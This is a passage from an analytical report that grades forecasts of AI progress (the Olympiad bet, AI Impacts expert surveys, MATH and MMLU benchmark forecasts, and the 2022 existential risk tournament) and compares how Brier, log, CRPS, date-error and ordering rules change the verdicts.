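Epoch AI's argument is a reason to infer less from the medal about AI's general abilities, but it doesn't justify the forecasters' probabilities. They knew that exam papers vary in difficulty and should have accounted for the chance of an easy one.

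| Rule | Verdict | What the rule rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, at 50% | all four wrong | thinking gold more likely than not, which none of them did |
| Brier score | Yudkowsky 0.71, domain experts 0.84, Christiano 0.85, superforecasters 0.95 | each extra percentage point on gold |
| Log score | Yudkowsky 2.6 bits, domain experts 3.5, Christiano 3.6, superforecasters 5.4 | each doubling of the probability of gold |
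| Date error | domain experts about 5 years, superforecasters about 10; no year from the two bettors | an earlier median |
| Within two years | both tournament groups miss | a median by mid-2027 |
| Hardest problem, log score | Christiano 0.06 bits; no forecast from the others | a low probability on something that did not happen in time |

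## Surveys that asked researchers for milestone dates

The Olympiad bet was a single question, so luck could decide it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, led three surveys that provide a longer record. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, she and her colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of several dozen tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. AI systems have since done many of them. In 2023, the writer Scott Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He called the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts "mind-boggling" and the 2022 forecasts "exceptionally poor", although both surveys asked the same questions of researchers from the same two conferences.

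### Who answered and what they forecast

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 people who had published at the conferences NIPS and ICML in 2015, of whom 352 replied. Each of the 32 tasks went to a random group of between 24 and 52 respondents. The researchers expected AI to manage 20 of the tasks within ten years, and Grace's team noted that this would allow people to check the forecasts.

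AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost every question and received 738 replies from about 4,271 people contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that widened the pool to authors from six publications, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. It asked about 39 tasks, seven of them new, and each received about 250 estimates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey by another team, which reworded so many questions that AI Impacts considers much of its data not directly comparable.

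The respondents were experts in AI, but few had special experience in forecasting. In the 2023 survey, which took about 16 minutes, each of them estimated when AI would be able to do four tasks. Only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when AI would match people at everything.

All three surveys asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A task can therefore become feasible well before anybody does it. Graders see only the date of a public demonstration, so forecasts that were too early look slightly worse than they were, and forecasts that were too late look slightly better.

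### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

Grace's teams asked every timing question in two ways. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Both kinds of answer are points on the same probability curve, so they should agree. In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, 17 years away. For those who gave probabilities, it was 34 years away.

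In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), Patrick Levermore, who worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found that asking for probabilities instead of dates gave later dates for five of ten tasks, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two. For example, when asked when AI would have an even chance of composing a US Top 40 song, the median respondent in 2016 said ten years. When asked for the chance of this within ten years, the median respondent said 27.5%.

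Other changes of wording had larger effects. In 2016 the researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2138. Grace's team regards these two questions as very similar. Alexander attributes the gap to most respondents never having considered the question in these terms and answering on the spot. I think opinions formed this way would shift with small changes in wording, which is a reason not to read too much into a hit or a miss of two or three years.

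Grace's team found no clear evidence on which way of asking is more accurate, so they combined the two. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. The combined median for writing a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade was 9.6 years, or 2026. Alexander used only the median answer to "when is there an even chance?", which was seven years, or 2023. His judges ruled that AI reached the milestone in 2023. So the 2016 survey's best-known success is either exactly right or three years too late, depending on which summary the grader uses.

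### Seven tasks that AI has done

The table lists seven of the 2016 tasks that Alexander counts as done. The even-chance columns come from his article. The combined medians are the published number of years added to 2016, rounded to a whole year.

| Task | 2016 combined median | 2016 even-chance answer | 2022 even-chance answer | Reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | Pluribus, a poker AI, beat players including a World Series champion |
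| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | ruling by Alexander's judges |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than those in training | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert with web access | 2023 | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than such an expert | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 | ChatGPT |
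| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | ruling by Alexander's judges |

Alexander says that ChatGPT satisfied five milestones but doesn't list them. The forecasts he quotes for those five match the forecasts for the four milestones in the table and a fifth, explaining an AI's moves in a computer game.

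The 2016 researchers did well on date error. Their combined medians missed by 2.3 years on average, and their even-chance answers by 2.1. The 2022 researchers missed by an average of 5.5 years, even though they answered six years later and two of the seven tasks were already done. Excluding those two tasks, their average miss was 5.3 years. The calculations here and in the rest of this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

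All seven 2016 forecasts were within five years of the actual date, on either summary, and so were five of the seven from 2022. But five years is a generous margin. Someone in 2016 who had guessed 2024 for every task would also have scored seven out of seven, with an average error of 2.4 years.

As a possible explanation for why the 2022 group did so much worse, Alexander cites "Platt's Law", Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away, whenever they are made. Something similar may happen with easier tasks, if people say "six years" to mean "hard, but not impossible". To test this, Alexander measured how far the forecast dates moved between the two surveys. The movement would have been zero if researchers had kept to the same dates, and six years if they had put the tasks the same number of years away each time. The median movement was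 three years. A habit of answering "five to ten years" happened to give good dates in 2016 for tasks that AI achieved between 2021 and 2023, but it gave bad dates in 2022.

### The mathematics forecasts

The tasks that Grace's team added in 2023 included solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans". The combined median forecast was 27 years, or 2050, the latest for any of the 39 tasks. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. Measured against that date, the median was 24 years too late.

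The condition about human input is open to dispute, since a proof made with AI may have needed people to steer the work. That matters for a strict yes/no resolution but much less for the date error, because the 2023 forecast would be close to correct only if AI needed more than two further decades to produce such a proof alone.

The survey's text does not include a probability for 2026. If the yearly chance were constant, a median of 27 years would imply about an 8% chance of a solution in the first three years or so, which gives a log score of 3.7 bits. If respondents expected the yearly chance to rise over time, as the superforecasters evidently did for Olympiad gold, their probability for 2026 was lower and their score would be worse.

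The researchers surveyed in 2022 did badly on the tasks in the table but look better on mathematics. Those surveyed in 2016 gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, by 2051. In 2022 the date was 2027. AI systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2026, so 2027 is likely to prove much the better forecast. Which survey is judged more accurate therefore depends partly on whether the grader includes mathematics.

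### Counting the tasks that are still open

All of these scores cover only tasks that AI has already done. Leaving out open questions biases the scores and can make a group that named sensible dates look too cautious.

The clearest case is Alexander's 2023 grading of the 2022 survey, which found that nine tasks came earlier than the researchers expected and none came on time or later. The earliest median on the 2022 list was 2024, so no task could have been late yet, and any task that AI had already done would count as early, however good the forecasts were.

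The number of tasks done early is more informative. Three of the nine tasks Alexander counted as done were already done before the 2022 survey opened, which left 29 tasks. If each had a 10% chance of being done by the time he graded them, we would expect about three to be done. Six were, so the researchers probably underestimated the pace. But one system accounted for five of the six, so this was closer to one large surprise than to six separate ones.

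The same calculation does not justify the answers on the three tasks that AI had already done. The 2022 respondents placed these tasks three to five years in the future, although they could have answered zero, as a few did.

Overdue tasks also change the verdict on the 2016 survey. Alexander's 2016 table counts 11 tasks as done, of which six came before the even-chance year, two came in that year and three came after it. On average they arrived 2.1 years early, which suggests that the researchers were too cautious. But five tasks had passed their even-chance year and were still undone in 2023:

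- beating the best players at the video game Angry Birds
- beating the best players at Starcraft
- beating beginners at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play
- folding laundry
- handling telephone banking

If each of the five overdue tasks is counted as late by the time that had already passed, the average for the 16 tasks falls from 2.1 years early to 0.8. It falls by another 0.3 for every further year in which all five remain undone. The count changes from six early and three late to six early and eight late. Alexander included the overdue tasks in his own count, reported six early and six late, and concluded that the researchers had no consistent bias. A strict count from his printed table gives two more late tasks, but under either count the researchers no longer appear too cautious.

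Scoring the 2023 survey only on the Riemann hypothesis would repeat the mistake, because six of the survey's 39 tasks had median forecasts more than ten years away. One of the six was installing the electrical wiring in a new house, at 17 years.

### One cut-off for all 32 tasks

Levermore avoided this bias by scoring every task on the 2016 list as of the same date, whether or not AI had done it. He used the probability that the median researcher had given to each task being feasible within five and a half years of the survey, which allowed for the year between a task becoming feasible and AI doing it. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

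*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* first gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, and the revised version gave them 0.21 after Levermore changed his mind about two tasks. He then tested whether different dates would have done better. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if the researchers had named dates 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 if they had named dates 1.5 times nearer. He concluded that they had the overall pace about right.

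It is harder to say whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score was much worse, 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers could tell the easier areas from the harder ones. But the shuffle is a weak comparison, because it keeps all of the confident forecasts and attaches them to the wrong tasks. Someone who expected AI to do nine of the 32 tasks, but had no idea which, could have given each task 28% and scored 0.22 if AI had done ten tasks or 0.23 if it had done eleven. The researchers' 0.21 is only slightly better. Levermore's method rounds most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, and he estimates that this and a second simplification made the researchers' score 5% to 10% worse.

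### The order of the milestones

Scoring by order checks only whether the tasks were achieved in the predicted order. The seven tasks in the table include 15 pairs with different actual years, and the 2016 combined medians put 11 of those pairs in the right order. The researchers correctly predicted that poker would come first. They expected Python code to come after sorting and factual questions, but it came before both.

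The order in which researchers expected tasks to be done also looks less accurate when unfinished tasks are counted. In 2016 they gave nine tasks at least an even chance of being done before 2023, and AI had done four of them (44%) by the time Alexander graded the forecasts. It had also done seven of the 23 tasks (30%) that they expected in 2023 or later, so an early forecast was only a mild sign that AI would soon do a task. For the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks researchers expected soonest and those AI did. Respondents to both surveys expected AI to win at Angry Birds before it did anything else on the list, but it still had not done so in 2023.

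According to Levermore, AI had moved faster than forecast at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics. The 2023 respondents expected mathematics to be among the last skills to arrive. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the respondents expected an AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics or prove publishable theorems.

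Scoring by order has an advantage over the other rules because it isn't affected when the whole field speeds up. A forecaster who got the sequence right but expected everything to take twice as long as it did would score poorly on date error but perfectly on order. The researchers surveyed in 2016, by contrast, were good on the average pace and much weaker on the sequence.

### Inside or outside the range

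The surveys also collected the dates by which researchers gave each task a 10% and a 90% chance of being completed, which together make an 80% range. By Alexander's account, only one outcome from the 2016 survey had fallen outside the researchers' range by 2023: AI had not won at Angry Birds, though they had been 90% sure it would have by then. Of the nine completed tasks from the 2022 survey, eight were completed before their 10% date.

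Both results depend heavily on when the grading took place. Seven years after the 2016 survey, most of the open tasks were still inside their ranges because the ranges had not ended. One year after the 2022 survey, any task AI had already completed had to fall near the early edge of its range or before it. A fair test of interval coverage would need to wait until most of the 90% dates had passed, which for some tasks will take decades.

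### Does it count as done?

Levermore gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks that AI had done by February 2023, so even a careful grader was unsure about a quarter of the list. Some of the doubt comes from the wording. The task of explaining an AI's moves in a game requires an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", but not that it be true. One reader of Levermore's post described a chess game in which ChatGPT explained all of its moves until it began making impossible ones, and thought ChatGPT had the skill of explaining. Levermore later changed his ruling on two tasks, this one and Starcraft. For Starcraft, the survey requires the AI to win using only a video of the screen, which is a stricter test than simply winning.

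Alexander's tables also disagree with each other. In his table for the 2016 survey, AI could transcribe accented speech by 2022 and construct a new view of a filmed scene by 2021, but his table for the 2022 survey lists both as undone. If both count as done, eleven milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 survey forecast, instead of nine. He dates the history essay to 2023 in the tables, but writes in the text that AI began writing such essays "last year", which was 2022. Using 2022 would make the forecast for that milestone a year off instead of exactly right.

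Levermore counted an ability only if a company had shown it in public by his February 2023 cut-off. He therefore excluded GPT-4, which came out shortly after he published his grades, although its abilities had probably existed before the cut-off. He acknowledged that this rule makes his total conservative, since the survey had asked about what was feasible.

| Rule | Verdict | What the rule rewarded |
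|---|---|---|
| Date error, seven completed tasks | 2016: 2.3 years (combined median) or 2.1 (even-chance answer); 2022: 5.5 years | a median near the actual year |
| Within five years, same tasks | 2016: 7 of 7; 2022: 5 of 7 | almost any answer in the following decade |
| Direction, completed tasks only | 2016: six came early, two on time, three late; 2022: nine early, none late | naming early dates |
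| Direction, overdue tasks included | 2016: six early, two on time, eight late | errors that balance |
| Order, completed tasks only | 2016: 11 of 15 pairs right | the right sequence among the tasks AI happened to finish |
| Order, all tasks | 2016: 4 of the 9 earliest done by 2023, and 7 of the other 23; 2022: correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 | knowing which skills AI would gain first |
| Range from the 10% date to the 90% date | 2016: one outcome outside; 2022: eight of nine completed tasks outside | wide ranges, and a grader who waits |
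| Brier score, all 32 tasks | 2016: 0.21, against about 0.22 for giving every task 28% | suitable probabilities for done and undone tasks alike |
| Date error, unsolved mathematics problem | 2023: 24 years too late | expecting fast progress in mathematics |

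## Predicted distributions for the MATH and MMLU tests

Test scores leave less room for dispute than the surveys, where grading meant arguing over whether AI had done a task at all. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on four tests as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, asking for a full probability distribution for each test and date. He used Hypermind, a forecasting platform that usually pays people according to a proper scoring rule. Each test had a prize pool of $5,000 covering all four years, an average of about $80 for each of the 60 to 70 participants.

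Two of the four tests, MATH and MMLU, have had most of the attention since. MATH is a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, which the AI must answer without a list of options. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high-school to professional level. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on MATH, and 89.8% on MMLU would count as expert level. The other two tests involved recognising actions in video clips and recognising images altered to fool the system.

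### The first year

The table compares the forecasters' medians for June 2022 with the actual scores. Point error is the gap between the two, in percentage points. Calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

| Test | Predicted | Actual | Point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6, too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4, too low |
| Video clips | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3, too low |
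| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8, too high |

Two of the four median forecasts were within ten points of the actual results, and the MMLU median missed that margin by less than half a point. The distributions did worse than the medians suggest, because the MATH and MMLU results both fell above the forecasters' 90% ranges. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

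The MATH result depended heavily on timing. Google published the 50.3% score, from a language model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecasters' 12.7% forecast would have been about six points too high, and they would have been judged slightly too optimistic about AI and mathematics.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were just bad at this task. The prizes were small, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH record using a tool without such limits. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the record would pass 50.3% by 2026, and the record did so four years early. Eli Lifland, who entered the contest, thought the width limit might explain his miss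 on MMLU but almost certainly not the one on MATH.

In 2021 the forecasters predicted 52% on MATH for 2025. Steinhardt found this astonishing and doubted that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%, so he was in no position to criticize them. He guessed that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse, but this can't be checked because none of them had written down a forecast.

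### Steinhardt enters a forecast

*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a forecast that Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour on in July 2022. They estimated the MATH score in several ways. If the record kept rising at its recent pace of 2.9 points a month, it would reach 85.1% by June 2023. Progress on new tests usually comes in a burst and then slows, so Steinhardt guessed 60% of that pace, which gives 71%. Adding up the likely technical improvements also gave about 71%. He put a 12% chance on no significant progress.

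His first draft for MATH had a median of 71%. He raised it to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%, and put 10% of his probability below 55% and 10% above 90%. For MMLU his median was 82%, with a quarter of his probability below 77% and a quarter above 89%. He said Hypermind's MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, since combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%.

The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, reported that these fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The table compares the July 2022 medians with two baseline forecasts built from his figures, one assuming no change and one assuming the trend would continue at full speed.

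| Forecast | MATH median | Point error | MMLU median | Point error | Within ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 3.4 | 82% | 4.4 | 2 of 2 |
| Metaculus | 74% | 4.4 | slightly above 82% | slightly below 4.4 | 2 of 2 |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 5.5 | 72.5% | 13.9 | 1 of 2 |
| No change | 50.3% | 19.3 | 67.5% | 18.9 | 0 of 2 |
| Trend continues | 85.1% | 15.5 | 89% | 2.6 | 1 of 2 |

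On MMLU, the trend line was more accurate than every forecaster. On MATH, it was far too high, because most of the improvement it extrapolated came from a single jump by Minerva. Hypermind's average error over the two tests was 9.7 points, slightly worse than the trend line's 9.1.

If the Metaculus median is the reference point, a direction score rates Steinhardt and Hypermind the same. Both were below the median on both tests, so both were right on MATH and wrong on MMLU, even though Steinhardt was only very slightly wrong on MMLU and Hypermind was wrong by about ten points.

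Steinhardt also graded the reasoning behind his forecast, which few forecasters do. The new MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on mathematics. He estimated that about 8 points of the gain came from training the model on its own step-by-step solutions, 5 from its size, 4 from a better balance of size and training data, and 2 from more data overall, while less specialised mathematical training lost 1 point. He had listed most of these factors the year before, but had forgotten that newer models would also see more data and that a new model could be worse than the old one in some respects. He called his reasoning "good but not great".

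The exclusion of one result changed the ranking on MATH. The paper with the 69.6% result also reported a version of the system that scored about ten points higher, but that version had trained on data the rules did not allow. With a result near 80%, Metaculus would have beaten Steinhardt by a point instead of losing by one. Some weeks after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% by writing and running code. One reader, who had helped collect the test's human scores, said such tools had never been allowed, but another found nothing in the Metaculus question that ruled them out. Steinhardt himself judged ambiguous cases on MATH, an arrangement he admitted was "a bit sketchy".

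### Narrow and wide forecasts

Steinhardt thought that Hypermind had beaten him on MATH, despite its worse median. Its distribution was narrower than his and still contained the result. We can roughly check his verdict by estimating his CRPS and log score from his published percentiles. We join the percentiles with straight lines and assume that test scores could not fall below the existing record or rise above 100%. The resulting curve puts the two results at his 42nd and 66th percentiles, so it is close to the one he entered. On MATH, it gives him a CRPS of 3.7 points and a log score of 5.4 bits.

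Suppose Hypermind's forecast was a bell curve centered on 64.1%. It would beat him on both scoring rules if its standard deviation was between about 3.6 and 11 points. His own forecast had a standard deviation equivalent to about 14 points. So the claim is plausible for a wide range of widths, although his median was two points closer to the actual result.

The first year's MMLU forecast shows the opposite. The result was 10.4 points above Hypermind's median and outside the 90% range, so if the forecast was a bell curve, its standard deviation was at most 6.3 points. Its log score was then at least 5.9 bits and its CRPS at least 7.1. A forecast with a median of 56%, a point further from the result, and a standard deviation of 12 would have scored 5.6 bits and 6.9, which is better on both rules, even though it put some probability on scores that AI had already passed. The limit on width in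 Hypermind's interface may therefore have hurt its forecasters' scores more than a slightly worse median would have.

Steinhardt's move towards the Metaculus crowd worsened his CRPS on MATH but improved his log score. His median went from 71% in the draft to 73% in the final version, further from the actual result, and his CRPS rose from 3.3 to 3.7. His log score improved from 5.6 bits to 5.4 because the final version put slightly more probability right around 70%. The gap in log score is small enough that a different method of interpolating between the percentiles could remove it.

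### A scale that stops at 100

Steinhardt's 80% range for MATH ran from 55% to 90%. The record was already 50.3% and could not fall, so his range covered 35 of the roughly 50 points still possible, and the result was unlikely to land outside it.

A better test is to compare him with a forecaster who knows only the current record and the maximum score of 100%, and who spreads probability evenly between the two.

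| Test and rule | Steinhardt | Flat forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, point error | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| MATH, CRPS | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| MATH, log score | 5.4 bits | 5.6 bits |
| MMLU, point error | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| MMLU, CRPS | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| MMLU, log score | 4.8 bits | 5.0 bits |

On MMLU, the forecast he spent an hour on beat a flat forecast by about a fifth of a bit on the log score but did no better on CRPS, and the flat forecast had the better median. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because a flat forecast in effect predicts rapid progress. It implies a gain of 25 points on MATH and 16 on MMLU in one year, and it would score badly on any test where results barely moved. Still, when someone's distribution covers most of what is possible, a result that falls inside it is weak evidence of skill.

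The ceiling of 100% also makes errors near the top of the scale look small. In July 2022 the Metaculus median for MATH in June 2025 was 88%. A separate question, Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% for 1 January 2025, so the forecast was at least 6.8 points too low. Hypermind's error on MMLU in 2023 was much larger in points, at 13.9, but an AI that scores 88% on MATH fails 12 problems in 100, while one that scores 94.8% fails about five. The table compares three misses on three scales. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones.

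| Forecast | Point error | Predicted failures ÷ actual failures | Actual odds ÷ predicted odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH, June 2022 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Hypermind, MMLU, June 2023 | 13.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Metaculus, MATH, June 2025 | at least 6.8 | at least 2.3 | at least 2.5 |

The well-known MATH miss of 2022 is the smallest of the three when measured by failures, but by far the worst when measured by odds. The Metaculus miss is the largest by failures and about equal to the third miss by odds. There is no correct choice of measure. Counting failures suits a user who has to clean up after each mistake, while counting points suits someone asking how much of the test remains. Du showed that the log score avoids this problem for whole distributions.

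### Did the experts beat the superforecasters?

Steinhardt's second review ended by ranking Metaculus and himself about level at the top, followed by the AI experts from the 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, then the tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The positions of Metaculus, Steinhardt and Hypermind are based on the 2023 results, but those of the two tournament groups are not, because the tournament's questions covered only 2024 and 2030.

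To grade those forecasts early, he used Metaculus's August 2023 forecast for 2024 in place of the actual result. He argued that it had an extra year of information and that Metaculus had done well the year before. He then checked how much probability Metaculus put above each group's 95th percentile, which should be about 5% if the group's forecast was sound.

| Group | Chance of MATH exceeding its 95th percentile | Chance of MMLU exceeding its 95th percentile |
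|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | about 25% | about 50% |
| AI experts | about 15% | about 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | no figure given |

The experts and Steinhardt gave almost the same median forecast for MATH in 2024, 80% and 80.7%. He did better than they did only because his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. He attributed the difference to practice, since novices usually make their ranges too narrow.

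The experts' ranges were also narrower than the superforecasters', but their 95th percentiles were higher. Their medians must therefore have been higher too, and so closer to any result above both medians. This gives the experts the smaller point error if scores rose as Metaculus forecast. Scoring by direction doesn't separate the groups, because both had medians below the Metaculus median.

The 2024 results favored the experts on both tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports that the experts had assigned a probability of 21.4% to the MATH outcome and the superforecasters 9.3%. For MMLU the figures were 25% and 7.2%. The experts' log scores were therefore 2.2 bits on MATH and 2.0 on MMLU, against 3.4 and 3.8 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The Brier score also favors the experts on both tests, and they win or tie under every scoring rule that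 the data allow.

If MATH and MMLU were independent, the two log scores would favour the experts as forecasters of AI by a factor of eight. But in 2023 GPT-4 held the MMLU record and a fine-tuned version of it held the MATH record, so a group that underrated the next generation of language models would miss on both tests. The evidence is therefore closer to one surprise than two, and a factor of two or three is a fairer estimate.

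Minerva's result came out close to the deadline for the tournament's first round. In that round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the existing record. Steinhardt suggests that some superforecasters ran out of time and that the experts may have heard the news sooner. One person who took part in both contests wrote that he stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. Early access to results helps a forecaster, but it is different from having better judgment about where AI is going.

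The ranking had also just reversed, since a year earlier Steinhardt had thought that experts underestimated progress more than professional forecasters did. He attributes the change partly to selection, since experts who volunteer a forecast may be better than those who don't, and partly to effort, since the earlier "forecasts" were remarks in hallways. Both explanations seem right, and both limit the conclusion to experts who take the time to write out a distribution. Metaculus, which is open to anyone, finished ahead of the experts, but only under a method that used Metaculus as the benchmark.

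### The later rounds

Steinhardt's reviews cover the first two of the four rounds. For MATH, the later medians of the 2021 Hypermind forecasts are also known: 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The 2023 median was 48.6 points too low. The 2025 median was at least 42.8 points too low, since the record had already reached 94.8% at the start of that year.

Metaculus forecasters kept revising their forecasts until the last moment, so their final medians are a poor measure of foresight. For June 2023, the final median on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.61%, only 0.2 points from the result, but GPT-4's score had been public for months.

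Forecasting for the last date in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed on 29 June 2025, with the question still awaiting resolution. By then the answer hardly mattered, because the record was already 94.8% and could rise by at most 5.2 points. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading tests often saturate within two years of release, and that questions from widely used tests have leaked into training data. MATH lasted nearly four years, which is long by that standard. Its forecasts were most informative in the first two years, which is also when they were least accurate.

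| Rule | Verdict | What the rule rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Point error, June 2023 (MATH, MMLU) | Steinhardt 3.4 and 4.4; Metaculus about the same; Hypermind 5.5 and 13.9 | a median near the result |
| Within ten points, June 2023 | Steinhardt and Metaculus 2 of 2; Hypermind 1 of 2 | avoiding one large miss |
| Direction, against the Metaculus median | Steinhardt and Hypermind both 1 of 2 | being on the right side, by any distance |
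| Position in the distribution | Steinhardt 41st and 66th percentiles; Hypermind inside its range on MATH, far above it on MMLU | wide ranges |
| CRPS and log score, MATH 2023 | Hypermind probably ahead of Steinhardt | a narrower curve that still held the result |
| CRPS and log score, MMLU 2023 | Steinhardt barely ahead of a flat forecast | any probability spread over high scores |
| Log score, 2024 results (MATH, MMLU) | experts 2.2 and 2.0 bits; superforecasters 3.4 and 3.8 | expecting language models to keep improving fast |

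## Superforecasters against experts in the 2022 risk tournament

Experts beat superforecasters on MATH and MMLU under almost every rule, but those were only two of the questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in one of the threats. In September 2025 the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which graded the 38 questions that had resolved by then. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters had given less than half as much probability as the experts to the AI results that occurred.

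### How the tournament worked

The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-run forecasts, such as those for 2024, could show whom to believe about the far future. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to learn from it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal that preceded the tournament, argued that debates about long-term dangers tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh rival claims.

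According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the merged teams debated again and submitted new forecasts. The organisers promised accuracy prizes on the questions about 2024 and 2030, and also rewarded persuasive arguments. The tournament had 59 questions. The institute's later count of 172 presumably treats each date within a question separately.

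According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead both groups to the same answers. In most risk categories, they still disagreed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely moved either group. The experts stayed more pessimistic, especially about AI. The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the experts at 6%.

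### One tournament, two verdicts

The Forecasting Research Institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. Experts and superforecasters had almost identical scores on questions within the experts' fields. The most accurate group in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a gap that was not statistically significant. On a bell curve, that is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. In its summary, the institute does not name the scoring rule it used for these figures or explain how it combined the questions.

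The second verdict comes from four AI results. Three are the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on long passages of text. The fourth is the Olympiad gold medal, which the superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability and the experts 8.6%. On average, the superforecasters gave the four results a probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

The table converts the published probabilities for the three tests into log scores, where lower is better. Calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

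| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' log score | Experts' log score | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 3.4 bits | 2.2 bits | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.8 bits | 2.0 bits | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.3 bits | 1.2 bits | 1.1 bits |

The Brier score ranks the two groups in the same order. If each of the four AI results counts as a yes/no event, the superforecasters average 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Both scores are much worse than the score for always forecasting 50%.

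The experts' leads on the three tests add up to 4.1 bits, which would favour them by a factor of 17 if the tests were independent. But QuALITY, like MATH and MMLU, tests language models, so it overlaps with them as much as they overlap with each other. If the three results count as one piece of evidence, they favour the experts by a factor of between 2 and 3.5, the range of the leads on single tests.

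These figures also describe whole groups and can hide large differences between members. Suppose half of a group gives an event a 2% chance and the other half gives it 40%. If the event happens, the group's mean forecast of 21% scores 2.3 bits, but its members score 3.5 bits on average. Some superforecasters probably beat many of the experts on these tests.

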